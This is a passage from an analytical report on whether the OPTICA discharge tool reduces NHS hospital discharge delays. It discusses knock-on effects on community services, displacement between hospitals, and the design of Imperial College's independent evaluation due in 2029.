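Gentry, Riley and Islam (2026) call discharge delays a significant driver of corridor care in *The longest wait to leave*, a report for the charity Age UK. Fewer delays would therefore plausibly mean fewer people in corridors, but this doesn't show that a discharge tool has achieved that. Nationally, delayed discharges have risen by about 70% since 2021, according to Age UK's analysis as reported by Pye (2026) in *Delayed discharges rise by 70% in five years, NHS England figures reveal*. Only a minority of trusts use OPTICA, so the rise isn't evidence against it, but any effect it has had has been too small to reverse the national trend.

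Little's law also applies to services outside hospital. The hospital in the earlier example, which uses its 24 spare beds to admit five more patients a day, also discharges five more a day. Local GPs therefore have about 1,800 extra discharge summaries a year to act on. If one of each day's five needs a carer at home for six weeks, home-care agencies will have 42 more clients at any one time. If the agencies lack the staff, those patients will stay in hospital and the 24 beds will gradually fill again.

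A tool can also reduce delays at one hospital by increasing them at another. For example, suppose two hospitals share ten care-home places a week and normally get five each. If the first buys a tool that helps its staff apply two days sooner, it might get seven places and leave the second with three. Delays would fall at the first hospital and rise at the second, with no gain for the area as a whole. An evaluation that used the second hospital as a control would overstate the tool's benefit even more, because the added delays there would widen the difference between the two hospitals.

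In NHS England's internal report, delays fell at trusts with OPTICA and rose elsewhere. This could be because the tool helped while pressure was growing everywhere, or because of displacement, with trusts using OPTICA filling care home places that other trusts' patients would have taken. There is no evidence of displacement, and many of the trusts are too far apart to compete for the same care homes. Adding up the delays at all the hospitals that share the same services would help to distinguish the two explanations.

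Imperial College Health Partners' *Case study* describes how two councils in north-west London, Hillingdon and Kensington and Chelsea, began using OPTICA alongside their local hospitals. NHS and council staff there can see and update the same information for the first time. This should reduce the time they spend phoning each other to find out who is waiting for what. It may also show the councils how many people will need care on a given day, early enough to look for carers.

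### The evaluation due in 2029

NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation that should answer some of these questions. Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), a draft that may change, proposes an interrupted time series for each trust, with matched trusts without the product as controls where the data allow. The researchers plan to pool the results and examine whether they vary with how heavily staff use the product. They also plan to include trusts where progress has been slow, so that enthusiasts don't dominate the sample, and to fix their methods before analysing outcomes.

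The researchers also plan to check any apparent gain in length of stay against where patients went and whether they were readmitted, if they can get the data. They will use interviews and a national survey to ask about unintended effects, including extra work. The draft's example outcomes do not include boarding or ambulance delays, but these could still be added because the researchers have yet to settle the final list with NHS England and hospital staff.

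The draft rules out randomisation as neither feasible nor appropriate. That is obviously right for trusts that already have OPTICA, but less obvious for those that don't. Somebody has to decide the order in which they get it, and drawing lots among the trusts that are ready would take little effort. Randomising whole areas, with all their hospitals and councils, would also deal with displacement.

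The final report is due in April 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government plans to keep the current contract until that year and start a new tender in late 2027. Officials will therefore have to specify what the next system should do more than a year before the evaluation ends. OPTICA is one of the first two products the Imperial team will analyse, so its results could be ready in time if NHS England asks for them early.
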